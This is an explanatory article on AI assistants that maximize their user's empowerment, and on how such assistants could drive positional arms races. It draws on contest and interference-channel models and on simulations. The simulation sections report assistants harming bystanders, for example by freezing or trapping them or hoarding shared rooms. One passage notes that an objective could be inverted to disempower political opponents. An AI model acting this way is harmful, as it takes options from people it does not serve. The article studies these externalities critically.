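# Positional arms races among people whose AI assistants each maximize their own user's options

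## What are empowerment-maximizing assistants and positional goods?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much control a person, animal or machine has over its own future. Several research groups have built AI assistants that try to increase their user's empowerment by widening the user's options, without first working out what the user wants. In economics, a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. Some things that widen a person's options, such as a degree, a high rank or more money than the neighbours have, do so partly by putting that person ahead of somebody else, so an assistant that pursues them for its user also affects people it does not serve.

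### Empowerment as a quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single yardstick that would spare designers from inventing a new goal function for every machine and every task. Their proposal treats the world as a communication channel. A person puts a message in by acting, and the message comes out as the state of the world some time later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel: the largest amount of information, in bits, that the person's actions can carry into later states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a situation s as

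$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

Here A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state of the world T steps later, and H is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. The first entropy term grows with the variety of later states. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the later state that remains even when we know which actions the person took. The maximum is over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the available action sequences.

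A person who can reliably reach eight different outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If she picks each with probability one eighth, an onlooker starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome and has none left after learning what she did. No other set of probabilities gives a larger reduction. With sixteen outcomes, her empowerment would be 4 bits. If a lottery with eight equally likely results determined the outcome whatever she did, both entropy terms would equal 3 bits and her empowerment would be zero.

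Outcomes count toward a person's empowerment only if she can reach them and they differ from one another. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person to pass through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening the fourth door and either of those two.

Salge, Glackin and Polani's introductory paper *Empowerment* (2013) uses a corkscrew to explain the measure's appeal. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness without representing what the person is preparing for, so a choice among eight ice-cream flavours and a choice among eight careers both score 3 bits.

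The maximum in the formula is hard to compute because it requires searching over every way a person might behave. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore use effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information, computed for the way the person actually acts. They add it up over time, giving later moments less weight. Someone who could reach eight outcomes but only chooses between two of them, equally often, has 3 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of effective empowerment. In a predictable world, someone who always does the same thing has zero effective empowerment, no matter how many outcomes they could reach.

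Two papers from October 2026, *The Geometry of Empowerment* and *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call the 2005 version "potential" empowerment to distinguish it from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment rates a situation, while effective empowerment rates a set of behaviours in that situation. An assistant that raises effective empowerment strengthens the influence of things its user already tends to do. Myers and colleagues count this as an advantage because it steers help toward states the person may want.

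### Assistants that do not need to know the goal

Assistants more commonly infer the user's goal from their behaviour and then help with that goal. The inference can go wrong when people act less rationally than modelled, or when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. An assistant that raises empowerment doesn't need to infer a goal. It increases the number of outcomes the user can reach, which makes the one they want more likely to be among them.

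Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world, a simulated board where a person walks toward a goal square and heavy blocks bar the way. The assistant could move the blocks, and it could see them and the person but not the goal. In one set of trials, four blocks boxed the person in at the centre of the grid. An assistant that inferred goals succeeded every time when it had only two candidates to consider and one was the real goal. Its success rate fell to 55% when the real goal was missing from that short list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal and the person stopped beside it, which gave the assistant nothing further to learn from. The empowerment-raising assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference with the short, correct list. The case for empowerment in this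 experiment therefore weakens as the assistant's knowledge of the goal improves.

In a study from the same paper, real people steered a simulated lunar lander with an assistant's help. True empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so Du and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the spread of end states instead. The assistant learned to stabilize the craft, and users landed it successfully more often.

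Myers and colleagues built a method that works in larger worlds. It learns compact representations of which future states tend to follow from which actions, then uses these representations to estimate effective empowerment. They tested it on grids with up to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players as the assistant's partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points with the new assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that inferred the partner's rewards. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human participants as a limitation.

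They also prove that, for long enough horizons, higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that every state is reachable. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct worlds with many things that a person can control but has no reason to care about. In some of these worlds, the interface with the highest empowerment leaves every goal the person might hold out of reach. The examples were designed to expose this problem, so they do not establish how often it would occur in practice, but they do show that a gain in empowerment, measured in bits, does not always benefit the person.

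Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended this work from games to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant suggests code as a programmer types. A language model first estimates how predictable each stretch of an existing program is, and the assistant then trains on the longest continuation that stays above a set level of probability. It learns to fill in the obvious part and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a standard model whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the alternative, and deleted less of what they had accepted. A majority also rated its suggestions as more relevant, but that difference was small enough to be chance. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues leave other kinds of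 coding to future work.

In each of these systems, an assistant serves one person, and the grid, kitchen or code editor contains no third party with plans of their own. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) note in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that earlier work on assistance without goals either paired one assistant with one simulated user or treated everyone else as an opponent.

Myers and colleagues assume a single human in their experiments. In their closing discussion, they point out that empowering that person is then the same as empowering everybody, which isn't true when more people are present. A designer could easily aim the method at one chosen individual, and Myers and colleagues warn that past inequalities of power call for care in choosing whom to empower. A designer could even reverse a sign to build an "assistant" that minimizes someone's empowerment, and they mention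 political opponents as a possible target. Objectives that combine the power of many people also exist in theory, including one proposed in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

### Positional goods and arms races

Empowerment is attractive partly because one formula applies to very different things. Salge and colleagues recall three examples from the 2005 work: money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. But a chimpanzee can rise in its group only if another falls, while more sugar around one bacterium need not mean less around the next.

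The economist Fred Hirsch drew a similar distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *On Positional Consumption and Technological Innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010) summarizes his "positional economy" as including goods, services, occupations and social relations that are scarce, by nature or by social arrangement, or that suffer from crowding as more people use them. For example, a seat on a company's board is scarce by social arrangement, while a quiet beach suffers from crowding because it stops being quiet once everyone can get there.

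Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, used the idea in an argument about waste. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) asks the reader to choose between two worlds. In one, you live in a house of 4,000 square feet and everyone else has 6,000. In the other, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people choose the second world, where their house is smaller but larger than their neighbours'. He then offers a choice between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, and most people take the four weeks. Housing is therefore positional in Frank's sense and holiday time is not, although he treats this as a matter of degree. Researchers have tried to estimate how positional particular goods are.

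A positional externality is the loss that one person's gain in a positional good imposes on others by lowering their relative standing. If one family builds a larger house, the house next door becomes smaller by comparison. The family has no reason to consider this loss when deciding what to build, just as a factory has no reason to consider the harm its smoke does to the town.

In a positional arms race, each person gains by raising effort or spending, but when everyone does so, the gains cancel out and the extra effort and money are wasted. Frank's model is the military arms race, in which two rival countries each buy more weapons, neither becomes safer, and both have less to spend at home. He adds that the race starts only because relative position matters more in armaments than in domestic consumption. If it mattered equally in both, the advantage of having more weapons than the rival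 would be offset by the disadvantage of falling behind in domestic consumption, and neither country would have a reason to shift its spending.

Frank attributes such races to rewards that depend on rank, rather than to envy, the common explanation. For example, a family that spends less on housing than others in its community may find that its children go to a worse school. Empowerment measures the states a person can reach, not how she feels about her neighbours. An assistant that maximizes it would be indifferent to a neighbour's larger kitchen, but it would respond to the school place because a better school leaves more futures open. Assistants without envy could therefore still push their users into a race, provided that the options at stake depend on rank.

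### A certificate and a fixed number of jobs

Suppose a hospital has ten posts to fill and forty equally qualified applicants, so each has a 25% chance. One applicant's assistant works out that a six-month certificate would put her at the top of the list. With it, she can take a post or turn it down, so her options have widened and the advice is good. The other thirty-nine applicants now compete for nine posts, and each one's chance drops to about 23%, a loss of roughly two percentage points that hardly any of them would notice. Together they lose 75 points, exactly what she gained, because the number of posts has not changed.

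If the other thirty-nine applicants have the same kind of assistant, they all get the same advice and earn the certificate too. Everyone's chance is back to 25%, but each applicant has put in six months of work and paid the course fee. Each assistant still advised its own user correctly, because an applicant who refused the advice while the others took it would have gone to the bottom of the list.

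The outcome depends on what the certificate does besides sorting people. If the course teaches something useful on the ward, patients gain even when every applicant has taken it. If other hospitals with unfilled posts recognize it, the applicants gain too. Bernardino and Araújo make a similar point about cars. Buyers may get a better car if they compete over driving performance, but manufacturers have no reason to improve the car if buyers are competing over a brand name. Most real credentials probably both sort people and provide some other benefit, and how much they do of each has to be determined empirically.

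### The question, and what it assumes

If many people each had an assistant that maximized its own user's empowerment and gave no weight to anyone else's, could everyone end up working harder without anyone gaining realized options or well-being? Realized options are the outcomes a person can bring about once everyone else has acted too. In the hospital example, the first applicant had more options while she alone had the certificate, but once the other applicants had it too, her realized options were the same as at the start.

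No society of such assistants exists, so the question is hypothetical. No widely deployed assistant is publicly known to have been trained to raise its user's empowerment over a lifetime. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who reviewed the research on empowerment as assistance in November 2026, describe proposals and experimental systems but name no deployed product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, calls for assistants that support human empowerment, but in a broad sense unrelated to channel capacity. A company could train an assistant on the narrower objective without disclosing it. The closest published system is Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, whose horizon is the text of a single program.

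Existing tools can still provide indirect evidence, because an assistant can take one side in a contest without an empowerment objective. When a chatbot rewrites a user's cover letter, for example, it works to improve that applicant's chances and does nothing for the other applicants.

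## Why could helping each person leave everyone where they started?

In the hospital example, forty applicants all follow sound advice, spend six months working on it, and end up with the same chance of a post as before. Two existing models let us calculate this effect. One, from communication engineering, measures options in bits, and the other, from economics, compares effort with the value of a prize. The numbers below were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a real population.

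### Other people's actions as noise

Like luck, other people can lower a person's empowerment by affecting what happens to her. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure for groups on this idea. In its model, each agent acts on its own future, and everyone else's actions add noise to the result. Engineers call this arrangement an interference channel and use it to study telephone lines and radio links that disturb one another.

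Shah and colleagues work with many dimensions and natural logarithms. In the simplest symmetric case, N people each try to steer a single number. Measured in bits, one person's empowerment is then

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{s + a(N-1)P}\right)$$

P is the strength with which each person acts, s is the background noise, and a is the coupling, meaning the share of one person's strength that spills over into another's outcome. The top of the fraction is a person's own action, and the bottom is everything that interferes with it. In the original model, P is a fixed budget that the agent can use without penalty. The argument here depends on the further assumption that P is effort, which a person or her assistant can increase.

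Suppose ten people, with a = 0.1 and s = 1, all start at an effort of 10. The other nine contribute 9 units of noise to each person's outcome and the background contributes 1, so the fraction equals 1 and everyone has 0.50 bits. Then one assistant raises its user's effort to 100. The table shows what that user gains, and what happens if the other assistants do the same.

| Her effort | Effort of the other nine | Her empowerment |
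|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 1.73 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 0.53 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 0.08 bits |

When only she moves, the noise for each of the others rises from 10 to 19, and each of them drops to 0.31 bits. Together they lose about 1.8 bits, while she gains about 1.2. When all ten move, each puts in ten times the effort for an extra 0.03 bits. More effort would hardly help, because the background noise is negligible by then and the signal-to-noise ratio settles at 1/(a(N−1)). With ten people and this coupling, nobody can get past 0.54 bits as long as everyone puts in the same effort.

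The last row of the table shows why nobody gains by stopping alone. A person's own effort appears only in the top of her fraction, so raising it always helps her, whatever the others do. Leshem and Zehavi (2007), in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel*, describe the same behaviour among communication links, where all users transmit at maximal power when they do not cooperate. They take this as part of the game's set-up rather than proving it, but in the one-dimensional case it follows directly from the formula. They add that the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own, can leave all players substantially worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

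In this example, nobody ends up with fewer bits than they started with. The only loss is the effort, which the formula does not count.

The comparison with communication links also has a limit. Leshem and Zehavi recall a result by the engineer Aydano Carleial that very strong interference does not reduce a channel's capacity, because a receiver that picks up the interfering message clearly enough can decode it and subtract it. A job applicant can't do the same with her rivals, since knowing exactly what they have done doesn't create another post. The channel model therefore suits cases where other people's plans make one's own future hard to steer better than it suits competition for a fixed number of places.

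### A contest for a fixed prize

For fixed places, economists use a contest model named after Gordon Tullock. N people compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort x at a cost of c per unit, and wins with a probability equal to her share of all the effort. If X stands for the total, person i can expect

$$V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - c\,x_i$$

She does best to raise her effort until one more unit adds exactly as much expected prize as it costs:

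$$V\,\frac{X - x_i}{X^2} = c$$

When the contestants are identical they all choose the same x, so X = Nx, and the condition becomes

$$x = \frac{V(N-1)}{cN^2}$$

*Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) confirms that identical contestants have a single equilibrium of this kind and relies on it in its analysis. With a prize of 100, ten contestants and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each spends 9 for a 10% chance of winning. That chance is worth 10, so each expects a net gain of 1, but together they spend 90 competing for the prize.

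Suppose assistants now halve the cost of effort for everybody. The formula then gives 18 units of effort instead of 9, but each unit costs half as much, so every contestant still spends 9 for a 10% chance. Spending per person is effort multiplied by c, which equals V(N−1)/N² and so does not depend on c. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) gives a more general reason for this in contests that reward rank. If we describe contestants as choosing how much to spend instead of how much effort to make, a change in their shared cost function changes only the amount of effort that each level of spending represents, and their equilibrium payoffs stay the same.

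A contestant who keeps her effort the same when effort becomes easier does worse. If she stays at 9 units while the others go to 18, she saves 4.5, but her chance of winning drops to 5.3% and her expected gain falls from 1 to 0.76. If she leaves the contest, she gains nothing.

If only one of the ten contestants has an assistant, and it halves her costs, she wins 53% of the time once everybody has adjusted, and her expected gain is about 28. The other nine become discouraged and each cut their effort from 9 units to 5, so each wins about 5% of the time. Total spending falls from 90 to about 70. Once the other nine get assistants too, total spending returns to 90 and her expected gain returns to 1. In this example, a study of early users would find a large benefit, but it would not measure what happens when everyone has the tool.

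Whether cheaper effort is useless or harmful depends on how the contest picks its winners. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a version in which cost grows with the square of effort and random noise affects who wins. Each contestant's equilibrium spending is V²/4A times a factor for the noise, where V is the value of a prize and A measures how costly effort is. Halving A therefore doubles what everyone spends, while the number of winners stays the same. If the prize is large enough, contestants together spend more than the prizes are worth. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, the fraction of the prize that goes to waste depends only on the number of contestants, and is 50% with two and 90% with ten.

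### Wrong forecasts and missing agreements

A race can start because each assistant wrongly expects other people's effort to stay the same. It can also start when every assistant forecasts correctly but has no way to hold everyone to less effort. These failures have different remedies, and the contest model shows how much of the waste each one causes.

If ten assistants halve their users' cost per unit of effort on the same day, and each assumes that the other nine contestants will stay at 9 units, each will recommend about 46 units, at a cost of 23. When all ten users follow this advice, each has a 10% chance of winning, which is worth only 10, and together they spend 231 on a prize of 100. Assistants that foresee one another's advice recommend 18 units at a cost of 9, which saves each user 14 compared with the mistaken forecast.

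Better forecasting does not reduce the remaining 9. At the original cost of 1 per unit, if all ten contestants limited their effort to one unit, each would still win 10% of the time, and her expected gain would be 9 instead of 1. But a contestant who correctly expects the others to hold back does best by raising her own effort to 21 units, which gives her a 70% chance of winning and an expected gain of 49. Every assistant can work this out, so the contestants won't hold back unless something enforces restraint, such as a bargained limit on effort.

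*Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith, 2007) describes a similar problem among radio devices. It studies two devices that share a band of frequencies without knowing how strongly they interfere with each other. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both spread their power evenly over the whole band and so interfere with each other. The same choices are also an equilibrium when both devices know everything, so information is not enough to make them use separate frequencies, and the paper warns of a "tragedy of the commons" on open frequencies. It also finds a case where ignorance makes things worse, because a device with priority can bluff a less informed newcomer into staying off the band.

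Both failures occur in the method of Shah and colleagues, which they tested on linked pendulums and a simulated flock. When an agent estimates its empowerment, it takes the other agents' behaviour into account and settles on a Nash equilibrium with them. But when it then picks its next action, it assumes that every other agent's action is zero. An agent that recalculates at every step can soon correct for that assumption, but correcting for it is harder for a person who has enrolled in a six-month course because her assistant assumed the same thing.

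### Does empowerment count effort?

An assistant that used the channel formula would not register the race as a problem. The formula has no term for effort, so the assistant would push its user as hard as possible and record a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 bits. Tiredness would affect the calculation only if it reduced what the user could do later.

A course fee reduces a person's savings, and with them the person's options. A month on the course also keeps the person from doing other things, but whether that loss counts depends on when the designer measures options. If the designer measures them only at a single moment after the course, as in the original definition, a free month counts only to the extent that it changes the options the person has at that moment. Myers and colleagues use a running total, which includes the options lost during the course.

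To see how the horizon affects the result, suppose a person normally has 3 bits of options each month. A six-month course cuts this to 1 bit while it lasts. Afterwards she has 4 bits if only she holds the certificate, 3 if everyone does, and 2 if everyone except her does. Adding up the monthly bits over five years gives the following totals.

| | Others skip the course | Others take the course |
|---|---|---|
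| She skips it | 180 | 126 |
| She takes it | 222 | 168 |

Taking the course is better for her whatever the others do, yet when everyone takes it they all finish with 168 instead of 180. Here the race reduces empowerment itself, because the measure includes people's time. Over one year, skipping the course is better for her whatever the others do. If they skip it, for example, she gets 36 by skipping it too and 30 by taking it. The advice changes at 18 months, so an assistant with a shorter horizon would keep its user out of this race and one with a longer horizon would send her into it.

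The theory doesn't specify a time horizon. Shah and colleagues chose 1.3 seconds for their pendulums, and the designer of a lifelong assistant would also have to choose one.

### When no race follows

If people barely affect one another, extra effort does give each of them more options. When the coupling in the channel example is 0.001 instead of 0.1, raising everyone's effort from 10 to 100 increases each person's options from 1.67 to 2.87 bits. There is still a ceiling, but it is much higher, at about 3.4 bits.

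How weak the coupling between people must be to avoid a dilemma depends on how powerful they are. In *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, Laufer, Leshem and Messer analyse two users of neighbouring telephone lines who share two frequency bands. Each user can keep to one band and leave the other to the neighbour, or spread over both. When the coupling between the lines is weak, both users spread and do better than if they had kept to separate bands. Past a threshold, spreading is still each user's best choice but leaves both worse off than keeping apart, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When the coupling is stronger still, the game becomes "Chicken", where each user wants to spread only if the other holds back.

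The threshold between the harmless case and the dilemma is

$$h = \frac{\sqrt{1+S}-1}{S}$$

where S is the strength of a user's signal relative to the background noise. For S = 10 the threshold is 0.23, and for S = 100 it is 0.09. Two users with a coupling of 0.1 are therefore in the harmless case at the lower strength and in a dilemma at the higher one. If people's situations resemble this game, a good that causes no trouble today could start a race once assistants make everyone more effective, even though the good itself has not changed.

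A race also fails to start if the prize grows in proportion to total effort. Suppose the prize in the Tullock contest is V = vX, where X is the total effort of all contestants and v is the value each unit of effort adds. The share of a contestant who puts in effort x is then vX times x/X, which equals vx. Each contestant's share depends only on her own effort, so she takes nothing from the others. A hospital that opened a new post for every newly qualified nurse would come close to this. Cases where skill creates some new places, but not enough for everyone, fall between this and a fixed prize.

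The third way out is effort that also does some good. If each unit of effort in the ten-person contest gives patients a benefit worth 1, the contestants' 90 units of effort produce 90 units of care, and society has wasted nothing. The contestants are no better off, since each still comes out ahead by only 1. Even a skill that benefits a contestant directly doesn't help her if it is worth less than the effort of acquiring it. It then acts like a cut in c, and she and her rivals put in more effort until the gain is gone.

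AI could change the mix of useful and useless effort. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) splits contestants' effort into a creative and a mechanistic part and assumes that AI makes an extra unit of mechanistic effort more productive. Whether assistants would then add to a wasteful race depends on how much mechanistic effort is worth to anyone outside the contest. A contest may also help an employer by picking out the more able people. The Tullock calculation leaves this out because it assumes identical people, but Michael Spence's signaling model covers it.

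Someone can lose even without a race. Laufer and colleagues also study a game they call "Bully", in which a strong line drowns out a weak one but receives little interference from it. The weak user cannot retaliate, so effort does not escalate on both sides. An assistant that serves only the strong user would have no reason to hold back, and the weak user would bear the loss.

### The market for pre-doctoral researchers

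*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to a real labour market. Many people who want a place on a leading doctoral programme in economics first spend a couple of years working for a professor. The pay is often lower than in finance or technology, and the main reward is a recommendation letter. Wang supposes that AI raises the research output of every professor and junior researcher, while the number of places on the top programmes stays fixed.

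Each professor can either use the new tools fully, which Wang calls "Escalate", or keep output where it was. Admissions committees rank candidates against one another, so a candidate with more to show has a better chance whatever the other professors decide. Escalating is therefore every professor's best choice, and they all do it. More candidates then have strong letters, and the chance of admission for each of them is roughly the number of places divided by the number of strong letters. With 100 places, a rise from 200 strong letters to 400 would cut that chance from 50% to 25%.

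Wang concludes that professors and junior researchers would all have been better off if nobody had escalated, but the fall in the chance of success for holders of strong letters does not establish this. If the number of candidates has not changed, their average chance hasn't either, because people who used to have weak letters gain what holders of strong letters lose. A loss for everyone has to come from what people give up to escalate, as in the Tullock contest.

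The argument about pay also has a problem. Wang assumes that pay adjusts until the job is only just worth taking, and infers that a less valuable letter must lead to lower pay or easier work. But lower pay would make the job even less attractive, so under Wang's own assumption, pay would have to rise or the work get easier. The junior researchers would then be exactly as well off as before. The model gives a clear reason to expect escalation, but its conclusions about who suffers are much less certain.

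Wang presents no new data but cites evidence that competition in economics was intensifying long before generative AI. According to the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, yearly submissions to the five leading journals nearly doubled between 1990 and 2012, while the number of articles published each year has fallen since the late 1970s. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%, and the average paper nearly tripled in length. These figures show that demands on authors rose, but not how much of the extra work is waste, since longer papers may also be better.

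AI might also change what the candidates compete on. Wang argues that professors will learn little about a junior researcher from polished code and literature reviews once AI can produce them, so they will base their letters on original ideas instead. Candidates would then compete on work that is harder to automate and possibly more valuable.

Wang proposes two tests of the arms-race prediction. If the prediction is right, the share of junior researchers who reach a top-ten programme should not rise noticeably after AI adoption, and successful applicants should need more co-authored papers than before. A fixed number of places would produce the first result even without a race, so the second test is more informative.

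## What happens in simulations when agents maximize empowerment in a shared world?

The channel and contest models assume that one person's effort leaves others worse off. In a simulation, the programmer defines the world and each agent's objective, so any loss to others must result from the agents' behavior. Nobody has simulated a society of empowerment-maximizing assistants, but smaller experiments cover parts of the question.

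### One assistant, one user and one bystander

Yang and colleagues study what an assistant does to a bystander, meaning a person it affects but does not serve. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. This leaves the rest of the team with fewer ways to organize their own work, even though the assistant has no goal of harming them.

To measure such a loss, Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's effective empowerment in two versions of the same world. The trained assistant acts in one version, and a reference assistant takes its place in the other:

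$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

J_B is the bystander's running total of effective empowerment. π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the reference assistant's. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The user and the bystander follow the same policies with either assistant, so any difference in J_B comes from the assistant.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which an assistant must disempower a bystander. Some of an assistant's actions raise the user's present and future empowerment while lowering the bystander's, such as closing a narrow passage when that helps the user. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and ends up disempowered unless the rest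 of the assistant's behaviour restores that much. The theorem does little more than identify which gains and losses to compare, and only experiments can show how often the losses are larger.

Yang and colleagues simulated a room of 5 by 5 squares in which a user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point on arrival and get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the goal. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander, and the reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up disempowered.

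| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, but those in the last two are not. The empowerment objective therefore did less harm when the assistant was most capable, the opposite of what one might expect from an objective that rewards control.

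Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, an assistant that pursues the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that raises empowerment estimates the user's future on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the disturbance and has less reason to freeze anyone. Second, an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user and is less likely to hinder the bystander by accident. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. Both assistants tended to leave the bystander trapped, but the one that pursued the goal did more damage because the corner was irrelevant to its goal. The other assistant was trying to widen the user's control over the whole room, including the corner.

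On this account, the assistant holds back because its forecast of the bystander is crude, not out of concern for her. An assistant that predicted her movements accurately might find freezing worthwhile. The choice of reference may also make the empowerment objective in the last row look better than it should. An assistant that acts at random and has a freeze button will presumably press it now and then, which lowers the level the bystander has to fall below to count as disempowered.

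The percentages measure how often the bystander lost control, not how much she lost, and they depend heavily on the layouts. In the 400 random layouts, the user started boxed in, which gave the assistant something to do. Yang and colleagues also built 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal, to test an objective that also counts the bystander. In 106 of these, the assistant that considered only its user's empowerment disempowered the bystander.

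"Control" also has a narrow meaning in these rooms. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each possible first step, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and checks how much the first step reveals about where the person ends up. A bystander who loses empowerment therefore has less influence over where she will be three steps later. The simulation doesn't model much larger and longer-lasting losses, such as being rejected for a job.

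Even so, the experiment shows that an assistant can take options from a third party without malice or any instruction to compete. An arms race depends on this externality. But no race can occur here, because the bystander has no assistant and never changes her behaviour. Her position is like that of the weak telephone line in the "Bully" game.

### Groups in which every agent maximizes its own empowerment

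Shah and colleagues let every agent pursue its own empowerment, using the interference-channel measure described earlier. Their smallest group is two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge. Empowerment here means control over one's own angle, so each agent tries to swing its pendulum upright, where a small push can send it either way.

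The result depended on the agents' relative strength. When one was much stronger, it tended to get upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than the dominant agent in an unequal pair.

An agent that could increase its own strength could therefore gain from becoming stronger than its partner, and the partner would have a reason to catch up. Shah and colleagues set the strengths in advance, so their experiment cannot show whether such a race would start. The race would not necessarily be wasteful. No selfish agent got its pendulum upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5, so two very weak agents could both benefit if both became stronger.

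In another version, the right-hand agent tried to maximize its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner then got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so under selfish control. The stronger the helper was, the weaker its partner could be and still get upright.

The larger group was a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn toward their neighbours' direction. With only this tendency, the agents soon lined up, and average empowerment fell because each agent had less and less control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the average stayed substantially higher. The flock stayed together and formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions.

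Selfish maximization thus left the average agent with more control, which is the reverse of an arms race. This is probably because headings are not scarce in the way hospital posts are, since one agent can turn north without using up a place for another. Steering also took no effort, so the agents had none to waste. The comparison is also limited because the alternative was a rule that made all the agents align their headings. Finding out whether selfishness left the flock worse off would require comparing it with a flock that chose its headings jointly.

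Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 in which every other member maximized the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock, who lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom to choose a direction. An objective that serves others can therefore also produce a very unequal result if it serves only one of them.

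Earlier research had found that selfish maximization can lead to different outcomes. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues describe some situations that resemble zero-sum games, where one agent can raise its empowerment only by lowering another's. In other situations, selfish agents all end up with high empowerment, and in a third type, their strategies reach something like a Nash equilibrium. Salge and colleagues add that nobody had yet formally worked out which situations belong to which type.

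In a 2007 simulation, Philippe Capdepuy and co-authors placed agents on a grid and gave them sensors for the number of other agents in each direction. An agent alone in empty space has little empowerment because its actions don't change what it senses, and an agent in a dense crowd has little because it cannot move. Agents that evolved to maximize their own empowerment arranged themselves into elaborate structures between these extremes. The presence of other agents increased their empowerment until crowding restricted their movement. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) later examined how information flows among several agents and how coordination affects that flow.

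### Language models that share scarce resources

Several experiments have made groups of language models, the technology behind today's AI assistants, compete for a limited resource. The agents choose a road, submit a job or decide whether to use a device, and none of them maximizes empowerment. The experiments are relevant because each agent acts separately on a shared resource, as assistants with different users would.

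In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini commute over two identical roads. A road's travel time rises from 20 minutes when it is almost empty to 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone 60. Each day the agents got a tip saying which road had been less crowded the day before. With the tip alone, they averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably follow the tip, about 96% took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

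The agents stayed on the crowded road for as long as the experiment ran, up to 100 rounds, although the other road was nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any driver who left the crowded road alone would have cut their journey from 95 minutes to 26, so this was not a Nash equilibrium. It was not an arms race either, because the even split in this game is both the best result for the group and one that no driver can improve on alone. Drivers who forecast each other correctly therefore need no agreement to reach it. The loss resembles the one that wrong forecasts caused in the contest model.

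The size of the loss depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered cut the average from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

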